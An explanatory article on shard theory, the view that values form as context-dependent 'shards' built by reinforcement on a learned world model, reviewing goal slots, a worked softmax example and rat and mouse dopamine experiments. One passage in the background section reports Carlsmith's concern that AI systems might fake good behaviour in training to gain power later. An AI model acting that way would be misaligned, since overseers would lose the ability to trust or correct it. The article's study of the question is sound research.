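# Shard theory's claim that values and world knowledge form together from reinforcement

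## Background: learning from reward, and the idea of a separate goal

Shard theory is an account of how a learning mind acquires values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022 as a theory of human values, and meant it to apply to artificial neural networks too. Both worked on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They held that reward changes how a learner makes decisions but does not, by itself, give the learner an aim, whereas textbooks often describe a learning system as aiming at reward. Their view conflicts with a common picture of an intelligent machine, in which the goal and the knowledge are separate parts and a designer could in principle replace the goal without changing the knowledge.

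### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. For example, a small robot might carry letters down an office corridor. At the end it can turn left to the mail room or right to the fire stairs. Its engineers want the letters in the mail room, so they write code that outputs 1 when a letter lands in the mail-room tray and 0 otherwise. That number is the *reward*, the signal that a learning process uses to strengthen or weaken the computations that came before it. The robot's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions. At the start the policy is close to random, and the robot turns left about half the time.

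Suppose the robot happens to turn left and drops a letter in the tray. It receives the reward of 1, and the learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside its controller so that it becomes more likely to turn left at that junction. A *reinforcement event* is an occasion like this, when reward changes the learner.

Policy gradient, one of the simplest algorithms, illustrates the arithmetic. In a minimal case, a single adjustable number $w$ sets the probability of a left turn, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, so $w = 0$ gives $p = 0.5$. After a left turn that earned reward $R$, the algorithm adds $R(1-p)$ to $w$. With $R = 1$, the first success moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. A second success adds about 0.38 and raises the probability to 0.71. A trip that ends at the fire stairs earns 0, so $w$ does not change. A modern neural network has billions of such numbers, but the reward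 still acts as a multiplier on the change to them. The robot need not detect the reward, because its controller may receive only camera images while the 1 goes to the training code. Researchers disagree about whether a trained system can nevertheless come to represent its reward and pursue it.

The left turn was only one of perhaps forty decisions on that trip. The robot also sped up, swerved round a potted plant and blinked a light. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which computations a reward strengthens. A common but crude rule credits every decision before the reward, and credits older ones less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the last decision gets full credit and a decision ten steps earlier gets about a third. Blinking the light gets credit too, but over many trips the robot reaches the tray about as often without blinking as with it, so the updates toward and away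 from blinking roughly cancel.

In the overview *Shard Theory*, David Udell (2022) guessed that the brain follows a similarly crude rule, strengthening whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds, except those that were already running just before. In Udell's example, an infant gets a lollipop onto the tongue for the first time. Credit assignment strengthens the reaching along with some random jitters, but the jitters don't reliably bring more lollipops, so they never become very strong. Credit goes to computations, which include more than movements. A reward can strengthen recognising a tray, or recalling that the mail room lies to the left, just as it can strengthen the turn of a wheel.

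### Learning from prediction

According to Udell's overview, reward alone is too sparse a signal to make a randomly wired learner competent in a complicated world, so a second kind of learning has to run beside it. In this second kind, called *predictive learning* or self-supervised learning, the learner predicts what comes next and corrects its errors, with no reward needed.

A language model is the clearest example of learning by prediction. Given the words "she put the kettle on the", it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the next word is "stove" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the training process scores the error as $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39, and adjusts the network to make "stove" more likely there. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. The text supplies the correct answer, so the model can learn from every word without anyone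 judging its predictions. Udell's human example is a person who guesses what something at the edge of their vision is, then looks straight at it and is sometimes surprised.

A learner that predicts well has some form of *world model*, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from an action. The reusable parts of a world model are *concepts*. For example, a learner can use the concept "stove" both to finish a sentence about kettles and to work out why a kitchen smells of gas. Concepts need not match any word that people use, and nobody has to put them in by hand.

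In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Pope said that most cognition in both people and language models comes from predictive learning, and that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning on top directs it. Developers of language models have mostly done the predictive training first and the reinforcement afterwards, while a person's reward circuitry is active from birth.

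### An agent in three parts

There is an older way to describe an agent, which owes more to decision theory and to early AI programs than to neural networks. It divides the agent into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. A traditional chess program has these parts on its surface. The rules of the game, written into the code, give the position that would follow from any move. The search works through long sequences of moves and replies. The objective is a scoring function, with so many points for a queen and so many for a safe king, and the program plays the move that leads to the best score. In symbols, the agent takes the action

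$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the world model gives to outcome $s$ if the agent does $a$, $U(s)$ is how good that outcome is by the objective, and "arg max" stands for the search for the best action.

If a minus sign is put in front of $U$, the program plays to lose, but it still knows the rules as well as before and searches just as fast. A *goal slot* is a supposed separate part of a mind that holds its objective and could likewise be refilled while its knowledge stayed the same. The phrase appears in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. In a passage that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope quote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Carlsmith describes analyses that treat a model as having a "goal-achieving engine"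 cleanly separable from its goal slot. On this view, if the contents of the slot change, the engine is "immediately and smoothly repurposed in pursuit of the new goal". Carlsmith was reporting how some analyses describe models, and who really held the view is disputed.

Engineers choose a neural network's size and training signal, but they don't write such parts into it. So for modern systems the goal slot is a guess about what training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Belrose and Pope also quote, introduced the current form of this possibility, in which a network has learned to search internally for options that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it.

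If a machine has a separate slot for its goal, it matters when its designers fill it. They could leave the slot empty, or put something trivial in it, while the machine spent a long time learning about the world. They could then write in the objective at the end, when the machine would have every concept they might want to use.

The goal slot is easy to confuse with the *orthogonality thesis*, which Filan summed up on AXRP as the idea that smart things can have basically arbitrary goals. That thesis is about which minds are possible, so someone could accept it and still doubt that any particular mind has a replaceable part that holds its goal.

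### Knowing and caring

The chess program with the minus sign represents winning exactly and uses that representation to choose losing moves. Many people who worry about advanced AI think something similar could happen with human values. A machine might model what people want in perfect detail, and predict their reactions better than they could themselves, yet treat this knowledge only as facts about its surroundings. Carlsmith cites the slogan for this worry, "the genie knows but doesn't care", in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025).

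Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the worry, described an imaginary device that grants wishes literally in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Its user wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and the device blows the building up, which satisfies the wish because it moves her out. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misreading the essay as a prediction that very advanced machines would have trouble understanding human values. Yudkowsky explained that the essay was about how complex human values are, and that this complexity matters because the difficulty lies in getting such a machine to *want* them.

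Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the two requirements together in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. An AI that does what people mean would have to understand what that involves and be motivated to do it. They think engineers could build such an AI in principle, but that present training methods are nowhere near precise enough.

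Designers have to give a machine its first objective while it is still ignorant, so they must write it in crude terms. Later the machine learns exactly what they meant, but it will judge any proposed change to its objective by the objective it already has, so its new understanding won't necessarily correct the old goal. One proposed solution is to wait until the machine has learned a good concept and then connect its motivation to that concept. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), which starts from the premise that goals guide actions and differ from knowledge, discusses plans of this kind, with "human flourishing" as an example of a learned concept to aim at.

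Knowing something means having an accurate concept of it, such as a concept of what people value. Caring about something means having one's decisions steered by it for its own sake. A good con artist knows what a lonely widower hopes for better than the widower's children do, but doesn't care about those hopes for their own sake, as the children do. Similarly, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers doesn't care about honesty in this sense. We can test for knowledge by asking for predictions, and for caring by observing choices, especially when acting on the thing in question requires a sacrifice and brings no other advantage. Neither definition requires the system to feel anything, so both can apply to a machine without settling whether it is conscious. In the three-part picture, knowing belongs to $P$ and caring to $U$.

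### Shard theory

In July 2022, Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, began a series of essays on the Alignment Forum with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The series is called *Shard Theory* (2022), and its central essay, "The shard theory of human values", followed that September. Turner took the name from Yudkowsky's phrase "shard of desire". The central claim is that values are *shards*, influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. On this view, reinforcement builds shards out of concepts in the learner's own world model, and learning never fills in a separate objective. CHAI's short notice of the work, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which sets off reward in the brain. Credit assignment strengthens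 the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to visit or the idea of telling a joke. After enough occasions like this, the person has a "friendship-shard", which pushes toward spending time with the friend when the friend is near.

On AXRP, Pope explained the decision to start with people by comparing it to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces every colour more exactly than a human copyist could, but it reproduces only what the camera records. If the brushwork or the smell of the paint turns out to matter, a second painter will have got some of it right without trying, while the photograph will have missed it entirely. Pope thinks human values are similar because nobody has a full list of what they contain. The safest way to reproduce them is therefore to repeat, as far as possible, the process that made them, which is a reason to find out what that process is. Udell described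 the result as a research programme covering reinforcement learners in general, both brains and machines, that aims to predict which values a learner will end up with from the pattern of rewards it receives. Udell also wrote that the attempt would probably not succeed.

Whether the theory is right depends on several questions, and they call for rather different kinds of evidence:

- What exactly is a shard, and how does a run of reinforcement events produce one?
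- In what sense can knowledge and values form together, if predictive learning needs no reward at all?
- Does it follow that a trained system has no goal slot? Did anybody think it had?
- How might a system on this account still know what people value and fail to care about it? One possibility is that its shards grew around a *proxy concept*, something that went along with the intended thing during training and came to steer decisions in its place.
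- People care about real things in the world but can grasp them only through their own concepts. Does reinforcement explain how a learner's values come to refer to the things themselves?
- Language models pick up concepts such as honesty and harm from text, before any reward reaches them. Is that a problem for the theory?
- Natural selection favoured success in passing on genes, and it produced people who mostly want other things. What does this show about training?
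- Do children come to understand right and wrong at the same time as they come to mind about it?
- Can genes give a person a value directly, or only a reward system and a brain that learns?
- What result, from a brain or from a neural network, would count against shard theory?

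## What a shard is and how reinforcement builds one

Pope and Turner define a *shard* of value as "the contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". "Downstream" means that the computations have their present strength because of those events. A person's juice shard, for example, is all the decision-making computations that past rewards for drinking juice have built up. A *subshard* is a component of a shard and can be as small as a rule to grab a juice pouch that comes into view.

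The *context* is a state of the learner's mind rather than a place. Whether a circuit in the brain fires depends on the signals it receives from other circuits, so the sight of a pouch, hunger, or the thought of a pouch in the next room might activate a juice shard. In the interview with Filan (2023), Pope added that the context can be the way someone is thinking. For example, when a person's thoughts turn rude, a shard might become active and push their next thoughts towards politeness, without any visible change in behaviour.

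The definition groups subshards by their history, not their aim. A family shard might include one subshard that favours plans in which the family is happy and another that favours plans in which one's mother is proud, and the two can conflict over a choice of career. So an observer can't infer a person's shards from their urges. Someone drawn to a box of donuts may have a donut shard, or may like the colleagues standing around it.

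Pope and Turner also use the word "value" for any contextual influence on decisions. A fondness for donuts counts, although they prefer to call it a donut shard because few people would list donuts among their values. In the discussion under Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, Turner gave the example of a reluctance to take COVID tests, which might come from once testing positive and having to isolate alone. Turner admitted that such a broad definition has a drawback. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, prefers the terms "desires" and "aversions". In Pope and Turner's sense, a person can value something and want to stop valuing it. For example, most people who fear spiders wish they didn't. In shard theory's terms, the shards active when they think about their own character favour losing the fear.

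The claim that human values are shards could turn out to be false, because "value" covers any contextual influence and "shard" covers only those that grew from reinforcement. A few influences clearly aren't shards. Pope granted, for example, that pulling a hand back from a hot stove is a sort of preference and that the genome specifies it directly.

### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner explain how a shard grows with a speculative story about a baby. They suppose that the genome builds a circuit that produces reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the baby is hungry. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. The sip produces reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the sip. After some repetitions, the baby has a reflex to move an arm towards a pouch in the middle of its visual field. At this stage it has almost no world model, and it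 behaves the same way whether or not there is more juice behind the baby.

Predictive learning then gives the baby a rough world model, so it can represent a pouch that is within reach but out of sight. One day the baby happens to turn round while representing juice behind it. It sees the pouch, grabs it by the old reflex, and gets a reward. The reward reinforces the turn as well as the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to turn when its world model places juice behind it. Psychologists call this gradual building up of complicated behaviour *shaping*. Udell extends the lollipop example similarly. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, reward strengthens the crying too.

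The baby can then learn to plan. To predict its own sensations, it has had to learn what its movements lead to, and reinforcement can now build rules that use those predictions. One useful rule would be to make any movement that the world model predicts will bring a pouch into view. Several such rules together make a crude planner. Pope and Turner think human planning works more like this than like a chess program's long search, with people extending a partial plan step by step, guided by rules of thumb.

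The baby has also acquired other shards, including one for friendly adults. If it turns towards the juice, then the adult, then the juice again, it gets neither, and Pope and Turner suppose that small penalties weaken this dithering. The shards' influences therefore have to combine to select one plan, a process Pope and Turner call *bidding*. When the juice shard bids for a plan, its activity raises the probability that the planner will carry that plan out. The shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice. Pope and Turner give no formula for how bids combine.

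### Why the shard is about juice

Pope and Turner argue that the baby comes to value juice rather than the reward itself, because reward strengthens only the computations that contributed to the decision. The baby recognised a pouch, predicted that turning would reveal it, and reached. Its choice did not depend on predicting that the action would set off its sugar circuit, so the rules that grow stronger are about juice. Pope told Filan that reward is the chisel that shapes a system's values and is not one of those values.

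The difference matters when the child grows up and learns that a wire in the brain could stimulate the sugar circuit directly. The world model correctly predicts that the wire would bring a great deal of reward, but also that a person with the wire would drink less juice, so the juice shard bids against having it put in. Pope and Turner apply the same reasoning to a pill that would make someone slightly more comfortable with murder. Most people would refuse it because their present shards bid against the futures it leads to.

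The argument depends heavily on the order in which a learner acquires its concepts. A baby has a concept of juice long before it has any concept of its own reward circuitry. Someone who already thinks about the pleasure while drinking juice could have that thought strengthened too, and Pope and Turner accept that shards for pleasant experience do form. Something similar could happen to a machine that could already predict its own reward and sometimes acted on the prediction. The argument also leaves open whether the baby's shard concerns juice, sweet drinks or crinkly pouches, because all of these were present every time the baby was rewarded.

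### A worked example

A small calculation can illustrate bidding and strengthening. It is not Pope and Turner's model, because they deliberately left open which reinforcement algorithm the brain uses.

Suppose the baby sits between a pouch and a friendly adult. The juice shard bids 2.0 for reaching towards the pouch, and the other shard bids 1.0 for reaching towards the adult. A standard way to turn bids into a choice is the *softmax*, which raises $e$ to the power of each bid and gives each option its share of the total:

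$$p_{\text{juice}} = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.73.$$

The baby reaches for the juice and receives a reward of 1. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm like the one in the mail robot example, changes both bids. With a step size of 0.5, the juice bid rises by $0.5 \times (1-0.73)$, or about 0.13, and the other bid falls by the same amount. The bids are now 2.13 and 0.87, and the probability of choosing juice next time rises from 0.73 to about 0.78.

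The baby had a 0.27 probability of reaching for the adult instead. If it had done so and received a reward of 1, each bid would have moved by 0.37, and the probability of choosing juice would have dropped from 0.73 to 0.57. Under this rule, a reward changes the learner more when it follows an unlikely choice than when it follows a likely one.

Suppose the baby also has a shard for splashing in the bath, which bids 3.0 whenever there is a bath. There is no bath in the room, so this shard adds nothing to the sum and the update to its bid is zero. It will still bid 3.0 at bath time, no matter how much juice the baby drinks before then.

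In a brain or a large network, contexts would match to varying degrees, and a shard would respond to predicted plans instead of carrying one fixed number. The adult shard loses strength here only because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, and the definition of a shard doesn't require that.

### Helping the child one can see

Pope and Turner use degrees of activation to explain an inconsistency that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. Most people, they suppose, would wade into a pond to save a drowning child even if it ruined an expensive pair of shoes, but few of them send what the shoes cost to save a child far away. According to shard theory, the relevant shard grew from occasions, nearly all face to face, when a person helped a child and saw the child cheer up. It is therefore most active when the person can see a child in trouble, less active when the person only knows about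 the child, and least active at the thought that people are suffering somewhere.

This fits the definition well, but Pope and Turner assume the reinforcement history instead of measuring it, and they suggest only tentatively that the reward might come from an inborn circuit that detects smiles. One alternative explanation is that someone standing at the pond can see exactly what to do and that no one else is doing it, while a distant donor can see neither. But since a context is a state of mind, distance by itself shouldn't affect a shard. A photograph or letter from one distant child should restore some of the pull, and charities apparently send them for this reason.

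### Shards and utility functions

The function $U$ in the three-part picture of an agent gives each outcome a single number, which stays the same wherever the agent is. A shard's influence, by contrast, depends on the situation. Pope and Turner illustrate the difference with a shopper who takes the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. An agent with fixed utilities for sweets, health and leisure would have no reason to avoid the aisle, because it could walk past and simply decide whether to buy any sweets. But the detour makes sense if the sweets shard is most active when sweets are in view. At the entrance, other shards have more influence. The world model predicts what will happen beside the shelves, and those shards bid for a route that keeps the sweets shard inactive. Pope made the same point to Filan about people who hide Oreos from themselves.

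This explanation requires at least one shard to use predictions about the shopper's own later choices, so that shard can't be a simple reflex. Someone who prefers utility functions could reply by assigning negative utility to the effort of resisting temptation, which makes the detour the best choice for an ordinary utility maximiser. But the utility theorist has to add that assumption, while context-dependence is already part of what a shard is. A shard also doesn't change if its context never occurs, so a shopper who has avoided the aisle for a year might find the craving as strong as ever on going back.

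The same approach explains choices about money less well. People often take 500 dollars today over 505 tomorrow, but choose 505 dollars in a year and a day over 500 in a year. Shard theory could explain this if near and distant payments activate different shards. Pope and Turner conceded that they had no satisfying account of why the payments would do so.

The theory's supporters differ on whether a mind's shards might eventually add up to a utility function. Pope told Filan that he used to expect shards to make every useful trade and insurance contract with each other, making the whole system behave like a utility maximiser. He came to think this would take far too much computation, because the system would have to predict all its future contexts and how strongly each shard would respond in them. Udell describes shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent too small to represent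 one, and thinks perfect negotiation among them would roughly maximise a blend of their aims. In the discussion under the overview, Turner objected that even assuming an ordering of possible worlds commits the theory to too much.

Pope's more general objection was that mathematicians can rewrite some neural networks as procedures that minimise an "energy function" without changing their outputs. Such a network optimises something, but the function concerns its internal numbers, so nobody can learn the network's preferences from it. Pope acknowledged that defenders of utility functions can answer that they mean functions over outcomes in a world model. His example therefore shows only that finding a function that a system optimises isn't enough to find its values.

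### Subagents and habits

Pope and Turner think that shards lack separate world models and mental workspaces, and that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. They reject the idea that shards are *subagents*, which some accounts of the mind describe as small rational agents within a person, each with its own beliefs and aims.

Udell's overview treats large shards as more sophisticated, clever enough to bargain and scheme. He uses this to explain why someone might turn down a place at a top law school. The person dislikes an egotistical streak in themselves and expects big-law life to reward it, so their other shards steer away while they still have enough influence. A commenter pointed out that the choice doesn't require scheming, because a single planner made up of individually stupid shards would also avoid a future in which its aims had changed.

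Habits are harder to separate from shards. A habit is roughly an action that a cue sets off whether or not the person still wants the result. The baby's first reflex is a habit, and so perhaps is the feeling that it's wrong to cross a road without looking, even when one knows the road is empty. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard includes such habits. The mature juice shard goes beyond habit because its bids depend on predicted results, so it would not bid for reaching towards a pouch that the world model represents as empty. The term therefore covers both reflexes and long-range plans, which is one reason critics complain that it lacks a precise definition.

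Filan, a vegan, was doubtful about the other end of this range, since he skips meat on a menu out of principle, not because he dislikes the taste. Pope answered that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry among their beliefs, which can lead them to extend moral concern to animals. This answer is compatible with shard theory, but it leaves out the rewards that would have built such a preference, which are much harder to guess than the rewards for drinking juice.

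### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls more than 90 percent of it, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, the Learning Subsystem. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which the genome wires for particular jobs. It sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem and can also trigger behavior on its own. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes them run.

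This division is compatible with shard theory, and Pope and Turner adopted Byrnes's conjecture about which brain regions start out mostly random. In the juice story, the sugar detector belongs to the Steering Subsystem and the juice shard grows in the Learning Subsystem. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since Byrnes gives a larger role to innate drives, including social ones.

Byrnes also stresses that the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as popularity, debt or soy sauce. He attributes an explicit goal like getting out of debt to a complicated interaction between innate drives and what a person has learned. Pope and Turner would look for the shards behind that goal. On both accounts, a person has to learn what debt is before they can have the goal of getting out of it.

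## In what sense knowledge and values form together

When someone's goal is to get out of debt, the knowledge comes first and the value second, yet people often summarise shard theory by saying that a mind learns its world model and its values jointly. "Together" can mean at least four things here:

- The same experiences feed both. A sip of juice rewards the baby and also teaches it what happens when someone squeezes a pouch.
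- The same signal builds both. Reward would then teach the baby what juice is, as well as make it reach for the juice.
- Both grow over the same period, so neither has to wait until the other is complete.
- Values depend on concepts because they are about them. A baby with no concept of juice can't have a shard that favours plans ending in juice.

Someone could accept that knowledge and values form together in one sense but not in others. For example, a medical student may learn anatomy and acquire a taste for coffee over the same five years, but the anatomy lectures don't cause the taste, and either could have happened without the other.

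### Two learning objectives

In their central essay, Pope and Turner describe the brain as having two learning objectives, predicting well and gaining reward. They attribute the world model to the first and shards to the second.

In an appendix, they speculate about how a baby might build a world model by prediction. The baby's first guesses are nearly all wrong, because much of its cortex starts out random. It can easily reduce its errors by predicting that the next moment will look like the last one. Then it learns to detect edges, and to anticipate how they will shift when its head moves. It uses its own motor commands to predict where its arms will be, which is the beginning of a model of itself. Eventually it learns that a toy that vanished when it turned its head will still be there when it turns back. The baby needs no reward to learn these things, because each one improves its predictions.

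Reward plays only a supporting role in this account. Pope and Turner suggest that it probably guides attention. For example, a crude inborn face detector might trigger reward when a face is in view, which would keep the baby looking at faces and provide more examples of faces for its predictive learning.

Pope and Turner infer that values don't form in earnest until the child has a rough first world model, because most values are about things in the world. Reinforcement starts earlier, as the baby's reflex for grabbing a pouch illustrates, but a reflex like that is hardly a value in the ordinary sense. Once the child has a first world model, both the model and the values can keep growing for decades.

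Pope and Turner's view therefore implies that values depend on world knowledge and start forming later, after which the two develop together for a long time. They assume that the same experiences can shape both. But they don't say that reward builds the world model, so the claim that knowledge and values form together from reinforcement is stronger than what they wrote.

### Learning a maze without reward

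In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats need reward to learn a maze. Each rat ran the maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook chart of the results, shows that by day 12 the third group performed as well as the rats that had found food all along. If the rats had needed food to learn the layout, the third group should have needed many more trials to catch up.

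Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats didn't show what they had learned until they had a use for it. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reinforcement affects performance rather than learning, making an animal more likely to show what it has already learned.

The result counts against the idea that knowledge requires reward, but it doesn't show that the rats acquired a value on day 11. They were hungry and wanted food all along, and on that day they learned where it was. The experiment also can't rule out that exploring was rewarding in itself, since dopamine neurons, which play a large part in learning from reward, respond to new stimuli as well as to food. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's later essay on "cognitive maps" in the light of later psychology badly distorts it. So it is safer to say that the rats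 learned something about the layout than that Tolman had discovered a world model in the modern sense.

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, ran a similar comparison while recording from between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once in the brains of mice. The mice ran through virtual corridors with photographs of textures, such as leaves, on the walls. One group could get water in one of two corridors, while another ran through both for a similar time and never got any. After training, many more neurons in the medial part of the visual cortex responded differently to the two corridors, and the change was similar in both groups. It didn't appear in mice that had seen only striped patterns.

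One change did require reward. In the mice that got water, a group of neurons towards the front of the visual areas became active in the water corridor and went quiet when the water arrived, as a signal predicting reward would. So these mice learned about the corridors and learned to expect water during the same runs, while the unrewarded mice learned only about the corridors.

In a further test, 11 mice spent ten days in the textured corridors without water. Seven others ran through striped corridors, and five had no such exposure. All of them then trained with water for five days. Only the mice that already knew the textures could distinguish the corridors on the first day they had to lick for water, but all three groups did well by the fifth day.

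In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (2024), mice learned to sort sounds faster if they also heard the sounds without reward, either before training or between training sessions. A few passive sessions in between could help as much as a long period beforehand. Brains can apparently learn from unrewarded exposure and from reward either in sequence or in alternation.

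### Dopamine and neutral associations

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably comes before the reward, the burst moves to the cue. This pattern resembles the error term in many reinforcement-learning algorithms, which is the difference between the reward that arrived and the reward the learner expected. On the standard account, dopamine only attaches a number to whatever came before it, representing roughly how good things are about to be, and adds nothing to the animal's knowledge of what is coming. Because its firing resembles a learning signal, dopamine is still the obvious place to look for a single signal that builds both knowledge and values.

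*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) extends an experiment that several of the same researchers published in 2017. In the earlier experiment, rats learned about cues that at first had nothing to do with food. For one rat, the cues might be a flashing light, a clicker, a siren and a tone. On the first day, the tone followed the flashing light sixteen times. On the second day, the clicker came on with the flashing light, and the tone still followed. A rat normally learns little about the clicker, because the flashing light already predicts the tone and there is no error to correct. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

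The experimenters had put a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons of 18 rats, so that blue light through an optical fibre made those neurons fire. They turned the blue light on for two seconds as the tone began. On comparison trials, which combined the flashing light with the siren, the blue light came two to three minutes after the tone. They then taught the rats that the tone brings sugar pellets, and finally played the clicker and the siren alone.

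The 18 rats checked the food cup more often during the clicker than during the siren. Another 19 rats without the protein treated the two sounds alike. No food had ever followed the clicker, so the stimulated rats must have connected it to the tone, and the tone to the pellets. The experimenters then made five of these rats ill just after they ate the pellets, and five others ill at a different time. The first five searched less for food when they heard the clicker, so they had evidently expected pellets in particular and not just something good. In a second experiment, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for two and a half seconds while one neutral cue gave way to another, which kept the rats from learning the link between the cues normally.

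In their 2020 study, Sharpe and colleagues also tested whether dopamine had made the clicker valuable. Rats will press a lever to hear a sound that has become valuable to them, even if no food follows. The researchers repeated the procedure with eight stimulated rats and eight comparison rats. The stimulated rats pressed no more for the clicker than for the siren, although they pressed more for the tone. In another experiment, a cue came before dopamine stimulation on 280 trials, and the rats still pressed for it no more than comparison rats did.

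Those two experiments used small groups, so they could have missed a modest effect on value. A further experiment, with 14 rats per group, separated the two explanations better. When rats hear one neutral sound follow another too many times, they stop showing the link in this kind of test, apparently because they come to treat the second sound as different when it follows the first than when it plays alone. If dopamine strengthens the link, stimulation should produce this overlearning sooner and the rats should search less for food, whereas if dopamine adds value, they should search more. The comparison rats searched more during the paired sound than during a control sound, but the stimulated rats did not show this difference.

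Dopamine can still build value under other conditions. In the first of the 2020 experiments, rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Sharpe and colleagues also cite work in which a cue became valuable after many direct pairings with stimulation alone.

So the same neurons may contribute to both knowledge and values, but this doesn't mean that reward builds both. The rats received no food while learning that the clicker goes with the tone, and the stimulation restored learning that normally depends on a prediction error. Dopamine may carry prediction errors in general, about sounds as well as sugar. The brain would then use one chemical signal for two objectives, and Pope and Turner's distinction would still hold. The shared-signal claim would have stronger support if the same burst both linked the clicker to the tone and made the rat want to hear the clicker. Sharpe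 and colleagues looked for this combination and did not find it.

Dopamine also provides evidence that values depend on knowledge. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* reviews an experiment in which rats learned that two cues went together and that one of them came before a reward. Their dopamine neurons then fired at the other cue too, though it had never come before a reward, so the response depended on what the rats knew about how the cues were related. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) similarly reports that the signal followed the links the mice perceived between cues, their own actions and the results.

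### How reward can reshape a concept

Reward might alter concepts without creating them. In an experiment published in 2001, neuroscientists played a 9-kilohertz tone to seven rats for two hours a day over twenty days. Half a second to a second after the tone, they electrically stimulated the midbrain region that contains many of the dopamine neurons. They then mapped which sounds each part of the rats' auditory cortex responded to best. The 9-kilohertz area took up 33 percent of the primary auditory cortex, compared with 23 percent in untrained rats, and the areas for nearby pitches shrank.

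The change didn't occur in three rats that received dopamine-blocking drugs before each session, or in rats that received only the tone or only the stimulation. The order of tone and stimulation also mattered. When a 4-kilohertz tone came before the stimulation and a 9-kilohertz tone came after it, the area for the first tone grew and the area for the second shrank. This resembles credit assignment, except that the signal strengthened the representation of a sound instead of a decision.

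Experiments on monkeys suggest that this doesn't depend on attention. Arsenault and Vanduffel stimulated the same midbrain region in macaques while showing them an image unrelated to their task. Brain scans then showed more activity for that image, in a pattern that was easier to distinguish from those for other images. *Stimulation of the ventral tegmental area induces visual cortical plasticity* reports changes in individual neurons after similar pairings, even though the monkeys were attending to a different, difficult task.

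This gives reward a somewhat larger role than Pope and Turner did when they suggested that it guides learning by directing attention. But forty hours of electrical stimulation is a strong and unnatural signal, and the rats could presumably hear 9-kilohertz tones before the experiment began. Zhong and colleagues also found that most of the changes in their mice happened without reward. On this evidence, reward can make a representation larger or sharper, but an animal doesn't need reward to form one.

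### Whether dividing up the options is already valuing

All of this treats knowledge and values as separate things that influence each other, but Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that in people they partly overlap. Before choosing, a person has to divide a huge number of possible actions and outcomes into a few options. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this division a *state space*. One person planning a free day asks whether to work or relax, while another asks whether to stay in or go out. Both may have all four concepts but use different ones to frame the choice.

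Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" This can lead to a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, and that some of her old values survive in the way she divides up her options. Many people would say instead that she has new values and an old habit of thought.

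The alternative is that a state space merely reflects values that reside elsewhere, and Aronowitz accepts this for some machines. Suppose engineers want a robot to escape hedge mazes quickly. They fix its reward first, and then choose the simplified map $c$ with the highest value of representation:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the expected utility of acting on the best plan made with that map, and $C(c)$ is the cost of computing with it. A robot that only has to find the exit can use a floor plan, but one that trims the hedges needs to represent their height. In both cases, the map follows from the reward, together with facts about the mazes and the robot's computer.

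People get their state spaces from other sources too. Nearly everyone treats moving from indoors to outdoors as a boundary between events, but other boundaries vary with language and personal history. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions contain information about a person's values that their present rewards don't determine, so the divisions are part of valuing.

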